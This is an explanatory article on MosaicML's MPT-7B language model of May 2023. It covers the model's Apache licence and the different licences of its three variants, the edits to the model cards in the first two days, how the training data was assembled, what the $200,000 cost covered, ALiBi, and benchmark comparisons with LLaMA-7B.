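# MPT-7B, MosaicML's commercially licensed language model of May 2023

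## What did MosaicML release in May 2023, and on what terms?

MPT-7B is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that the San Francisco start-up MosaicML released on 5 May 2023. The company published it under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use. It also released three variants, one each for following instructions, conversation and long fiction. MosaicML said the model matched the quality of LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size that Meta had licensed for research only, and put the training cost at about $200,000. The training text included copyrighted books, and authors later sued over their use.

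A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next in a passage. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. A model with no other training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers get more useful behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers.

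Nearly all the expense is in training the base model. *Introducing MPT-7B*, MosaicML's announcement, now hosted by its later owner Databricks, put the cost of each fine-tuned variant at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. A company that starts from someone else's base model therefore avoids most of the expense. It can do this with an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. The company can then run and fine-tune the model on its own machines, without sending its data to an outside firm. But "open-weight" refers only to access, and the licence determines whether the company may lawfully use the model in its business.

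MosaicML made money from a platform on which customers trained and ran their own models. A customer picked a model size, uploaded its data and reserved computing power, and MosaicML's software managed the job. The company gave away part of that software (the training library Composer, a data-loading tool and the model code) and kept the systems that ran the jobs proprietary. MosaicML's chief scientist, Jonathan Frankle, used the launch to publicize a customer, the coding company Replit, which had taken a three-billion-parameter code model from idea to completion in ten days with the same tools.

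MosaicML described MPT-7B as a demonstration. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) agreed, writing in *Introducing MPT-7B* on the day of the release that MosaicML was giving the models away mainly to show how cheap and capable its training service was. That motive helps explain the generous terms, because a firm that builds on a free model still needs somewhere to fine-tune it, and MosaicML sold that service. The demonstration seems to have worked, since Databricks, a much larger data company, agreed within two months to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion, as Willison noted in *Databricks Signs Definitive Agreement to Acquire MosaicML, a Leading Generative AI Platform*.

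### The gap that LLaMA left

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Its smallest version, LLaMA-7B, had trained on a trillion tokens, an unusually large amount for its size. Training a small model on more text improves it without raising the cost of running it, which suits a business with a modest budget. However, Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence for non-commercial research. Someone leaked the weights within days and copies spread widely, but downloading a leaked copy did not give anyone a licence to use it. Popular fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, such as Stanford's Alpaca, carried the same non-commercial restriction.

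Businesses had other models to choose from. The table lists the licence and amount of training text for the main ones at the start of May 2023.

| Model | Developer | Licence of the weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Meta | Non-commercial research only | 1 trillion |
| Pythia-12B | EleutherAI | Apache 2.0 | 300 billion |
| Dolly 2.0 (12B) | Databricks | MIT, another permissive licence | 300 billion (Pythia-12B), then fine-tuning |
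| StableLM-Alpha-7B | Stability AI | CC BY-SA 4.0, a share-alike licence | 800 billion |
| OpenLLaMA-7B preview | Berkeley AI Research | Apache 2.0 | 300 billion |
| RedPajama-INCITE-3B | Together | Apache 2.0 | 800 billion |
| MPT-7B | MosaicML | Apache 2.0 | 1 trillion |

The counts for Pythia, StableLM and OpenLLaMA come from the Databricks post by MosaicML, a competitor. They support its case against Pythia and OpenLLaMA better than its case against StableLM, which was trained on four-fifths as much text as MPT-7B. Some of the low counts also reflect the projects' aims or unfinished training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia to study how models change during training, not to make the best model it could. OpenLLaMA was an unfinished attempt to reproduce LLaMA from open data. Together was attempting much the same and published its first RedPajama models on the day MosaicML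 released MPT-7B, while its seven-billion-parameter model was still in training.

Both of those projects finished trillion-token models in June, so MosaicML's lead on this measure lasted about a month. Wolfe argued in *Democratizing AI* that earlier open base models either performed poorly compared with proprietary ones or were open only to researchers, and he credited MPT-7B and its larger successor, MPT-30B, with changing that.

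### Four models, three licences

MosaicML released the base model and its three variants together. The licences below are the ones MosaicML listed at release in *MPT-7B*, the base model's card (the descriptive page that accompanies a model's weights). Later changes are in brackets.

| Model | Purpose | Tuning data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B (Base) | Starting point for fine-tuning | None | Apache 2.0 |
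| MPT-7B-Instruct | Following short instructions | Dolly-15k and part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | CC-By-SA-3.0 (later Apache 2.0) |
| MPT-7B-Chat | Conversation over several turns | ShareGPT-Vicuna, HC3, Alpaca, Helpful and Harmless, Evol-Instruct | CC-By-NC-SA-4.0 |
| MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+ | Reading and writing fiction of up to 65,000 tokens and more | Fiction from the Books3 dataset | Apache 2.0 (non-commercial for part of 6 May 2023) |

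Only Chat barred commercial use, apart from StoryWriter's brief change of licence on the day after release.

Apache 2.0 gives everyone a permanent, irrevocable and free copyright licence to copy, change and redistribute the work. Each contributor also licenses any patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe, and a user who brings a patent suit over the work loses that patent licence. Anyone who redistributes the work must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Nobody has to publish their changes, so a company can fine-tune MPT-7B on its own records, sell access to the result and keep the new weights secret.

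The other two licences come from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard terms mostly for text, images and music. CC-By-SA-3.0 permits commercial use, but its share-alike condition requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to license it on the same or compatible terms. A bank that fine-tuned Instruct and ran it only on its own servers would not have to license its version to anyone. If a software firm shipped its tuned weights to customers, however, it would have to let them copy and redistribute those weights, even to a competitor. That could be a reason for the software firm to start from the base model instead.

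MPT-7B-Chat's licence, CC-By-NC-SA-4.0, keeps the share-alike condition and prohibits any use primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. A shop could not use the model to answer customers on its website, for example, though a student could experiment with it.

### How the tuning data shaped the terms

The variants have different licences because MosaicML trained them on different data. In the Databricks post, MosaicML wrote that it liked the commercial licence of Dolly-15k but wanted more data for Instruct, so it added a subset of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. This quadrupled the size of the dataset and still allowed commercial use. Dolly-15k consists of about 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks employees wrote. Databricks had published it under CC-By-SA-3.0, and MosaicML released Instruct under the same licence. MosaicML also released the combined dataset.

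MosaicML trained Chat on most of the popular conversation datasets of that spring, nearly all of which contained output from OpenAI's models. ShareGPT-Vicuna is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Stanford researchers generated the Alpaca data by prompting an OpenAI model and released it for non-commercial use. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, and Evol-Instruct contains simple instructions that an OpenAI model rewrote into harder ones. OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers from using its output to develop competing models. Willison made the connection at once, describing Chat as non-commercial and trained on OpenAI data.

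The obstacle was the lack of permission from OpenAI rather than the use of machine-written text in itself. MosaicML used the Helpful and Harmless data in both variants, and that data also contains a language model's output, because it records conversations between paid workers and Anthropic's models. Anthropic had published it under a permissive licence.

It is much less clear how far the law obliged MosaicML to carry these restrictions over. A share-alike condition applies to adaptations of a work, and in 2023 it was an open question whether a tuned model counts as an adaptation of its tuning data. Databricks tuned its Dolly 2.0 model on the same share-alike dataset and released it under the MIT licence, so it evidently thought the condition did not apply, or did not mind. OpenAI's terms were a contract with its own customers, and it is doubtful that they bound a company that had downloaded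 the text from somebody else. MosaicML took the cautious course with Instruct and Chat, but it gave StoryWriter the most permissive licence of the three variants, even though that model was tuned on full-text books, many of them under copyright.

### Two days of corrections

Copies of the MPT-7B cards disagree about some of these licences, especially Instruct's. Hugging Face, the website where MosaicML published the weights, keeps the revisions of each card, so readers can put the versions in order.

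The first corrections came within hours. On 5 May a user of the site, ronitHF (2023), pointed out in *Update README.md* that the "Model License" line on Instruct's card read Apache 2.0, and proposed changing it to CC-By-SA-3.0. A MosaicML employee accepted the change the same day. Chat's card had the same mistake, which was more serious there because the line expressly permitted commercial use. In *Update README.md*, jacobfulano (2023) replaced it with the non-commercial licence. Someone had most likely copied the base model's card and forgotten to change the line.

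MPT-7B-Instruct was first released under CC-By-SA-3.0, the licence on its early model card, MosaicML's *MPT-7B-Instruct*. A user's copy from about August 2023, Trelis' *mpt-7b-instruct-hosted-inference-8bit*, still has that label. The licence later changed to Apache 2.0, which is listed for Instruct in a later version of the base model's card, preserved in gretelai's *MPT-7B*, and eventually appeared on Instruct's own page. The exact date of the change and the reason for it are unknown. Databricks may have dropped the share-alike condition after completing its purchase of MosaicML in July 2023, since it was better placed than most to do so as the publisher of Dolly-15k, but this is a guess.

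StoryWriter's terms changed twice in one day. Jonathan Frankle's account, jfrankle, first changed the model's licence on the base model's card from Apache 2.0 to a non-commercial Creative Commons licence (*Update README.md*). The note to a matching change in StoryWriter's own repository gives the reason as "our desire that this model not be used commercially" (MosaicML, *Commit History*). In a second *Update README.md*, jfrankle restored Apache 2.0. MosaicML's *Commit History* (2023) dates both edits of the base card to 6 May but gives no reason for the reversal. A non-commercial licence would have had limited effect by then, because an Apache grant is irrevocable and people had been downloading the model for a day.

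That second edit also toned down the commercial promise for the whole model family. Frankle deleted the statement that MosaicML had open-sourced the base model "for commercial use", and changed "Licensed for commercial use" to "Licensed for the possibility of commercial use". A new disclaimer advised users to consult an attorney before using the model commercially. The edit also damaged the citation at the foot of the card, where the title of MosaicML's announcement now ended in "ly Usable LLMs". These changes did not alter the licence, but a business that read the announcement on Friday and the card on Saturday would have come away with different impressions of how safe the model was to build on.

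In a Hugging Face discussion, *The license of this model doesn't seem to be valid*, a user argued that MosaicML had never properly applied Apache 2.0 because the repository contained no copy of the licence text. The user also complained that the disclaimer undercut the point of having a licence. MosaicML closed the discussion as "won't change". The argument about the missing file is weak, because Apache 2.0 requires only people who redistribute a work to include the text. The owner can grant the licence by clearly saying so. MosaicML later added the file to Instruct's repository, on 5 March 2024 going by MosaicML's *Commit History* there and a matching entry for the larger MPT-30B-Instruct in MosaicML's *Commit History* (2024). The base model's repository, MosaicML's *mpt-7b*, received its copy at about the same time.

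MosaicML's Hugging Face page now lists five models, all from the older MosaicBERT family, and no MPT models. Because the Apache license is permanent, anyone who kept a copy of MPT-7B may still use and share it.

### Was it open source?

MosaicML called MPT-7B "open source" in the title of its announcement. In May 2023 there was no agreed definition of that term for language models. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, including Apache 2.0, had a definition only for software. In October 2024 the OSI published one for AI systems. Under that definition, a developer must release the weights and the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system, all on approved terms. The training data may stay private, but the developer must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system,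 and must say where to get any parts that others can obtain.

The base model meets the first requirement because MosaicML released its weights under Apache 2.0. The company also did more than most developers of the time to share its code, publishing LLM Foundry, its codebase for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. The platform that managed the training run remained proprietary, but another team could train the same model without it.

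The data is harder to judge. MosaicML did not publish the trillion tokens in the form used for training, but it did describe how it put them together. The model card lists ten sources, with the size of each, its share of the mix and the number of passes made over it in training. The Databricks post adds filtering rules. From one large web collection, for instance, MosaicML kept only documents of 200 to 50,000 words in which at least 92% of the characters were letters or digits. A competent team could build something close to the original from this, but the OSI would also want the filtering code, which these descriptions do not include.

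The OSAI Index's *MPT* entry, an independent assessment of the larger MPT-30B, credits MosaicML with open weights and well-documented code. It also says that a precise specification of the source data is hard to find and that there is no datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. The first criticism applies less to MPT-7B, whose model card lists its training data by source.

By the OSI's 2024 definition, the base model is close to open source but probably doesn't meet the requirement for data-processing code. Instruct is in much the same position, since it now has an Apache licence and its tuning dataset is public. Chat does not qualify, however well MosaicML documented it, because the definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, including business.

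## How were the models built, and what did the reported $200,000 cover?

MosaicML trained the base model on one trillion tokens from ten public collections of English text and code, in the proportions it gave on the model card. A pass is one complete run through a collection.

| Collection | Contents | Share of tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, English part | Web pages | 33% | 0.14 |
| C4, deduplicated | Web pages | 29.9% | 2.98 |
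| RedPajama, CommonCrawl part | Web pages | 10% | 0.11 |
| The Stack, 18 languages | Program code | 10% | 0.22 |
| RedPajama, Wikipedia part | Encyclopedia articles | 4% | 8.21 |
| The Stack, Markdown part | Mostly software documentation | 3.5% | 0.33 |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 3.3% | 0.68 |
| RedPajama-Books | Books | 3% | 1.15 |
| RedPajama, preprint part | Scientific preprints | 1.9% | 0.68 |
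| RedPajama, StackExchange part | Questions and answers | 1.4% | 0.68 |

Nearly three-quarters of the tokens came from web pages. All three web collections descend from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. MosaicML went through C4 almost three times during training but used only a fraction of the other two. The figures for mC4 seem to contain an error. The card gives its size as 418 billion tokens, of which MosaicML used 330 billion, but that would be 0.79 of a pass, not the 0.14 listed. A size of 2,418 billion would fit, so someone probably dropped the first digit.

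MosaicML cleaned mC4 with simple counting rules. It removed documents of more than 500 words if a single word made up over 7.5% of the text, and shorter documents if a single word made up over 30%. Rules like these catch spam and lists without human review. According to Databricks, the limits on document length were meant to raise the average length of the training documents.

MosaicML removed the 20% of C4 documents that were most similar to others, using semantic deduplication, which compares documents by meaning and not only by wording. Its internal experiments had shown that this improved models trained on C4. Training then repeated the remaining text almost three times, so the aim was evidently to repeat better text rather than to avoid repetition. The Databricks post describes no comparison of documents across collections, so the same web page could have entered the mix through two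 or three of them.

The code came from a version of The Stack that its publishers had cut from 6.4 to 2.9 terabytes by removing near-copies. MosaicML kept 18 of the dataset's 358 programming languages, including Python, Java, C++, Fortran and OCaml but not JavaScript. MosaicML's experiments suggested that code could make up as much as 20% of the training mix without harming the model's performance on ordinary language, and the company settled on 10%. That figure excludes Markdown files because they are mostly prose.

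The non-profit Allen Institute for AI supplied the academic papers, already filtered. There were 9.9 million, all open access and in English, with at least 500 words and five paragraphs each. MosaicML took web pages and Wikipedia articles from RedPajama partly to bring the model's knowledge up to 2023, since mC4 ended in August 2022.

### Nine and a half days of training

MPT-7B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. MosaicML trained it on 440 Nvidia A100 GPUs. At each step, the model predicted the tokens in 1,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens, four sequences per GPU, and the software then adjusted the weights. At that batch size, a trillion tokens takes about 277,000 steps, or about one every three seconds over the 9.5 days of training.

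Long training runs like this often go wrong. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, normally falls slowly, but it can jump and may not recover. Engineers then have to restart from a saved copy of the weights, perhaps making smaller adjustments to the weights or leaving out the text that seemed to cause the jump. MosaicML reported no such jumps and no changes to the settings during the run.

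MosaicML credited two choices, ALiBi and the Lion optimizer. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is a way of encoding word order that MosaicML found made loss spikes less of a problem. An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses them to decide how far to move it. Lion keeps one average and uses only its sign, so every parameter moves up or down by about the same amount and a batch of strange text can't cause an enormous adjustment.

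Lion also halves the optimizer's memory use, but this would have made little difference for the base model, because MosaicML's software split the weights and the optimizer's averages among all the GPUs. Assuming 32-bit storage, dropping one average would have saved about 60 megabytes of each GPU's 40 gigabytes. Greater stability would have been a better reason to use Lion, although the evidence for it is thin. The Databricks post gives no results from a matched run with AdamW or ordinary position encoding, and one smooth run is not enough to tell which choice made it smooth, or whether MosaicML was lucky.

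The evidence for automatic recovery is better. Hardware failed four times during the run, and each time MosaicML's platform detected the fault, paused the job, excluded the broken machine and restarted training without human help. The data-loading software also helped, since it could resume from any point in the dataset without rereading the earlier data.

Four failures in about 100,000 GPU-hours is one every 25,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single eight-GPU server would have a failure about once every four months, while a 440-GPU job would have one every two or three days. Each failure stops the whole job because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. For a customer without engineers on call at night, automatic recovery was probably more useful than a slightly better optimizer.

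### Working out the price

The reported $200,000 is the cost of running 440 GPUs for 9.5 days. That is 100,320 GPU-hours, which comes to $200,640 at $2 an hour, the rate MosaicML charged customers who reserved A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory. The 9.5 days run from the start of the job to its end, so the cost includes time spent saving copies of the weights, testing the model periodically and restarting after hardware failures.

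A rough check shows that this hardware was enough for the job. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, training took about 4 × 10²² operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, so 440 of them could have done at most 1.13 × 10²³ in 9.5 days. On this estimate, MosaicML got about 36% of the theoretical maximum.

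Databricks put utilisation for MPT models at 40–60%. Including the work of comparing tokens with one another adds about 8% to the computation at this sequence length and raises the estimate to about 39%, which closes most of the gap. The rest could easily be time that the GPUs spent on something other than training. If testing, saving and restarting took a little over eight of the 228 hours, utilisation during training would be 40%. The estimate is therefore consistent with Databricks' figures, but it puts the flagship run at the bottom of the advertised range. At 60%, the same training would have taken about six days and cost about $129,000.

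This sensitivity explains why MosaicML pursued small savings. It used the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, partly because it represents runs of spaces compactly, so indented code takes fewer tokens. MosaicML padded the model's vocabulary from the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens to 50,432, a multiple of 128 that suits the hardware better. In early experiments, this alone raised utilisation by up to four percentage points.

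The $200,000 covers only the final training run. It excludes the experiments on vocabulary size, deduplication, the proportion of code and the overall data mix, and MosaicML did not say what those cost. It also excludes salaries and the two years MosaicML had spent developing its software. MosaicML said that a small team prepared the data and built all four models in a few weeks, but did not give the team's size. If the team had ten people who each cost their employer $300,000 a year, four weeks of their work would cost about $230,000, which is more than the GPUs cost.

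The hourly rate also calls for caution because MosaicML set it. It shows what a customer would have paid, and MosaicML's own costs may have been higher or lower. Each 50-cent change in the rate changes the total by about $50,000. The $200,000 is best understood as the price of repeating a run with an established recipe. It was fair to advertise that price to customers who wanted to follow the recipe, but a company training on medical records, for example, would have needed to run its own experiments.

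Fine-tuning cost far less than training the base model. MosaicML's *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023), the model card for the fiction variant, says that training took about two days on eight A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At MosaicML's rate of $2.50 an hour per GPU, this would cost about $960, less than half a percent of the base model's cost and within the range that MosaicML gave for all three variants.

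### How ALiBi encodes distance

A transformer needs a way to tell the order of the words it reads. Older designs add a position vector, a list of numbers that stands for "first", "second" and so on, to each token's representation. Such models tend to fail on inputs longer than those they trained on. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained a model with the original type of position vector on sequences of 512 tokens. Its predictions improved slightly with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady up to 50 and then got worse.

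They proposed ALiBi as a replacement. It has no position vectors and instead makes distant tokens count for less. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers, and then works as follows:

1. The head multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, including its own. This gives every token a score for relevance.
2. It subtracts a penalty from each score, equal to a fixed slope times the distance in tokens. The current token loses nothing, the one before it loses one slope, and the one before that loses two.
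3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The conversion is exponential, so subtracting 1 from a score cuts that token's weight to about 37% of what it would have been, relative to the others.
4. It averages the tokens' values according to those weights and passes the result on.

Only the second step is new. Each head has its own slope, so some heads give most weight to the last few words while others give more weight to words further back. In a model with n heads, head h has a slope of 2^(−8h/n). With 32 heads, the steepest slope is about 0.84 and the flattest is 1/256. Press and colleagues chose this pattern after trying about ten sets of slopes by hand. They also tried models that learned their slopes in training, but these performed poorly on longer inputs.

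With ALiBi, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens predicted sequences of 2,048 tokens as well as a conventional model trained at that length, and it trained 11% faster. Performance peaked at roughly twice the training length but was still strong at 10,000 tokens. MosaicML said ALiBi eliminates limits on context length. It does remove the hard limit, because its penalty is defined for any distance between tokens, but a model that accepts a long text does not necessarily use the beginning of it.

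How far back a head can usefully look depends on the 8 in the formula. Software treats this number as an adjustable setting, here called b. Keras' *AlibiBias*, a reference page for a machine-learning library, gives the first slope as 2^(−b/n), with 8 as the default for b. MosaicML kept the default for the base model, and the settings file for Instruct, MosaicML's *mpt-7b-instruct / config.json*, has the same value. StoryWriter's value could differ, because it has a separate settings file, listed in MosaicML's *mpt-7b-storywriter*. Neither the announcement nor StoryWriter's card gives that value.

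The choice would matter a lot at StoryWriter's length. The table shows how much the flattest of 32 heads subtracts from a score, and the factor by which this reduces the token's weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

| Distance in tokens | Penalty if b = 8 | Weight multiplied by | Penalty if b = 16 | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
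| 65,536 | 256 | about 10⁻¹¹¹ | 1 | 0.37 |

If b is 8, no head can in practice attend directly from the end of a 65,536-token text to its beginning. Information could still travel in hops. A token might pick up information from a thousand tokens earlier, and a later token might pick it up from there. The model's 32 layers allow for 32 hops, though details would probably get lost. If b is 16, the heads with the flattest slopes can attend to the whole text. But the base model was trained with b at 8, so fine-tuning would also have had to adapt it to a new slope in every head.

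### Fine-tuning for 65,000 tokens

MosaicML built StoryWriter from the base model, which had been trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. It trained the model for another 2,500 steps, still on next-token prediction, using excerpts of 65,536 tokens from the fiction in Books3. If each of the eight GPUs handled one excerpt per step, this added about 1.3 billion tokens of training, roughly a tenth of a percent of the amount used for the base model.

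MosaicML saved a lot of money by leaving the long texts until the end of training. Comparing tokens with one another adds about 8% to the rest of the arithmetic at a length of 2,048 tokens, but more than 250% at 65,536. Training the base model at 65,536 tokens throughout would have taken over three times as many operations.

At the time, no other open-source model had a context longer than about 4,000 tokens, according to MosaicML, and OpenAI's GPT-4 came in versions with 8,000 and 32,000. Willison (2023), in *5th May 2023*, called StoryWriter's context length "previously unheard of". To demonstrate it, MosaicML gave the model the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, 67,873 tokens, followed by the word "EPILOGUE". StoryWriter processed the novel in about 20 seconds and then wrote at about 105 words a minute, more slowly than the other variants because its input was so long.

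The epilogue that MosaicML published is in the first person, like the novel, and mentions Gatsby and West Egg. It isn't very coherent. The narrator learns from a newspaper that Gatsby is dead, although in the novel he is there when the body is found and arranges the funeral. A few lines later he reads that Gatsby has been seen in New York and "had become a great man". MosaicML picked this epilogue from several. The demonstration shows that the model could take in a whole short novel and keep writing in roughly the right style, but it is little evidence of how much of the novel the model used. The last few pages would have supplied the narrator's voice and the main names, and the base model's training data very likely included web discussions of such a famous book.

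MosaicML then tested inputs and outputs totalling 84,000 tokens, about 28% beyond the length used in fine-tuning and well below the doubling at which Press and colleagues saw performance peak. MosaicML's announcement and StoryWriter's card both give the hardware for the 84,000 tokens as a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, but the base model's card, citing the announcement, gives 80,000 tokens on just one of those GPUs.

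One GPU may well have been enough. StoryWriter's weights take up 13.3 gigabytes, and storing the keys and values for 80,000 tokens at 16-bit precision takes about 42 more, which leaves some 25 gigabytes free. Still, the model card's only source for the claim is the announcement, so the run on eight GPUs is the one to rely on. Anyone trying to repeat it from the model card would also have had a problem, because the sample code for raising the limit to 83,968 tokens loads the base model, which had never trained on anything longer than 2,048.

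## Was MPT-7B a real alternative to LLaMA?

MosaicML used 12 tests to support its claim that MPT-7B matched LLaMA-7B. Eleven came from collections that researchers commonly use, and MosaicML made the twelfth from Jeopardy questions. Each model scored higher on six. According to Databricks, both beat the other open models in the comparison, some of which were much larger.

All 12 tests were zero-shot, meaning that the model received each question without any worked examples. A five-shot test puts five solved questions before each new one. In many such tests, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. Scores therefore depend on the tester's small decisions, such as what words to put around the question or whether to correct for answer length. MosaicML ran every model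 through its own software with no extra wording, and published the software so that others could check the results.

These decisions can change a comparison considerably. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023), Meta's paper on LLaMA's successor, reports that LLaMA-7B beat MPT-7B by 5.8 points on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. *BTLM-3B-8K* (Dey, Soboleva et al., 2023), a paper mostly by staff of the chip maker Cerebras, reports a lead of 1.6 points on the same benchmark. Both tests were zero-shot.

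A count of wins also doesn't show the margins. A model that won six tests by half a point each and lost six by five points each would appear to have tied.

### Where the match held

The table gives average scores out of 100 from Meta and Cerebras. The two laboratories grouped the tests differently, so each score can be compared only with others from the same laboratory.

| Kind of task | MPT-7B (Meta's tests) | LLaMA-7B (Meta's tests) | MPT-7B (Cerebras' tests) | LLaMA-7B (Cerebras' tests) |
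|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 57.5 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| World knowledge | 41.0 | 46.2 | 42.7 | 45.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.8 | 35.1 | 28.5 | 35.2 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Code | 20.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 12.1 |

Meta had an interest in making LLaMA look good, although Touvron and colleagues used the higher of their own score for MPT-7B and a published one. Cerebras was promoting a smaller model of its own and had no obvious reason to favour either LLaMA or MPT-7B.

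MosaicML's claim was roughly right for common sense and reading comprehension, where LLaMA-7B led in both by at most 3.4 points. LLaMA-7B had a clearer lead on factual knowledge. Neither model could do much mathematics.

MPT-7B was better than LLaMA-7B at code. One of the tests, HumanEval, gives a model the description of a Python function and then runs the code it writes. Dey and colleagues found that MPT-7B solved 15.4% of these problems with one attempt at each and 54.2% with 100, compared with 12.1% and 35.9% for LLaMA-7B. They linked MPT-7B's strength to the large share of code in its training data, 13.5% if Markdown files count. A developer who wanted a base for a coding assistant therefore had a reason to choose MPT-7B besides its better licence.

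MPT-7B scored well below LLaMA-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school to professional level. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. In Meta's five-shot test, MPT-7B scored less than two points above guessing, while LLaMA-7B scored ten points above it. The gap was widest in the social sciences, where MPT-7B scored 27.1% and LLaMA-7B scored 38.3%.

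It is not obvious why MPT-7B did so poorly. It had as many parameters and training tokens as LLaMA-7B and the second version of OpenLLaMA-7B, which scored 40.4 in the Cerebras tests, so the cause was more likely MosaicML's data or training method than the model's size. The format of the test may also have mattered. MPT-7B answered 70% of the easier science questions in another benchmark correctly without any examples, so it had learned some science. But on CommonsenseQA, where Meta gave it seven worked examples and each question had five options, it scored 21.3%, again close to guessing, while LLaMA-7B scored 33.6%. That one test accounts for nearly half of LLaMA-7B's lead in Meta's common-sense average. Perhaps MPT-7B had trouble using worked examples to choose from a list, which would be a weakness in a product that sorts emails into categories, for example.

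MosaicML's researchers knew their testing was limited. Abhinav Venigalla, who led the training run, said in a May 2023 podcast interview, Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, that the team had been "flying a little bit blind". It had relied on a small set of common-sense tasks and comparisons with other open models. That fits the later results, in which MPT-7B and LLaMA had similar scores on common sense but very different scores on exam questions.

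Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, doubted that any of the standard tests measured what users wanted, since people mostly ask for free text, not a choice between four answers. As training went on, the team reread the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. One prompt asked for games for both a three-year-old and a seven-year-old, and Frankle found this more valuable than the scores. He had a point, but MosaicML offered standard test scores as the evidence for its claim.

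Speed also mattered to businesses. MosaicML said that MPT-7B generated text 1.5 to 2 times as fast as models such as LLaMA-7B when all ran on standard Hugging Face software. Much of the speedup came from building in FlashAttention, which does the same attention calculation faster.

### Instruct and Chat

MosaicML offered much less evidence for the variants. It described MPT-7B-Instruct as effective "anecdotally", and expected it to compete with the larger Dolly 2.0 because MPT-7B had been trained on more text than Dolly's base model.

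Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared MPT-7B-Chat with their new Llama 2-Chat model of the same size. Three raters judged each pair of answers, and Llama 2-Chat won on 60% of the prompts. The researchers warned that their prompts included no coding or reasoning, and the raters often disagreed. Still, the defeat was not overwhelming, given that MosaicML had tuned its model on public datasets for at most a few thousand dollars, while Meta had spent months on Llama 2-Chat and trained it on a large collection of human preferences.

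### StoryWriter's long context

StoryWriter could accept far more text than LLaMA-7B, which was limited to 2,048 tokens. A team from LMSYS Org, the research group behind the chatbot Vicuna, tested how well StoryWriter could find information in long texts. LMSYS Org's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) describes two tasks:

- **Topic retrieval:** The model reads a long conversation made up of several discussions, each of 400 to 600 tokens, and has to name the first topic.
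- **Line retrieval:** The model reads a long list of labelled numbers and has to give the number that belongs to one label.

StoryWriter barely reached 50% on topic retrieval at 16,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the 84,000 that MosaicML advertised. On line retrieval it fell to about 30%. The test was somewhat unfair to StoryWriter because MosaicML had trained it only to continue fiction, although LMSYS Org listed it as instruction-tuned. LMSYS Org tried to allow for such problems by counting only the cases in which a model followed the instructions.

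StoryWriter still did better than the original LLaMA models, which scored almost zero on anything longer than 2,048 tokens. It found the first topic about half the time, although that topic was up to 16,000 tokens back. With ALiBi's default setting, no attention head could in practice have attended that far back directly, so either MosaicML had used flatter slopes or the information had travelled through several layers.

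LLaMA soon caught up on context length. The LMSYS team compressed LLaMA's position numbers to fit 16,384 positions into the range the model was trained on, then fine-tuned it on long conversations. This cost about $300 for the seven-billion-parameter version. The 13-billion-parameter version was close to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on topic retrieval and far better than StoryWriter, though it was almost twice StoryWriter's size. Li, Shao and colleagues later concluded in a workshop paper on the same tests, *How Long Can Context Length of Open-Source LLMs truly Promise?*, that many open models fell short of their advertised length.

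ALiBi may also have done little to extend StoryWriter beyond its training length. Dey and colleagues found that their own ALiBi model coped with longer texts early in training but lost the ability as training went on. After training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, it did poorly on anything much longer, and further training at 8,192 tokens extended its range only to about 9,200. They suggested that earlier results had looked better because the models had trained on so little text. StoryWriter's ability to handle 65,000 tokens probably owed more to MosaicML's fine-tuning at that length than to ALiBi.

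The fine-tuning seems to have made StoryWriter worse at short tasks. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) lists average scores on six standard tests, taken from a public leaderboard. The base model scored 44.28 and StoryWriter 39.31.

### Safety

MosaicML reported no safety tests for any of the four models in its announcement. On the base model's card, it warned against using the model for human-facing interactions without further guardrails, which developers building products on it would have to add themselves.

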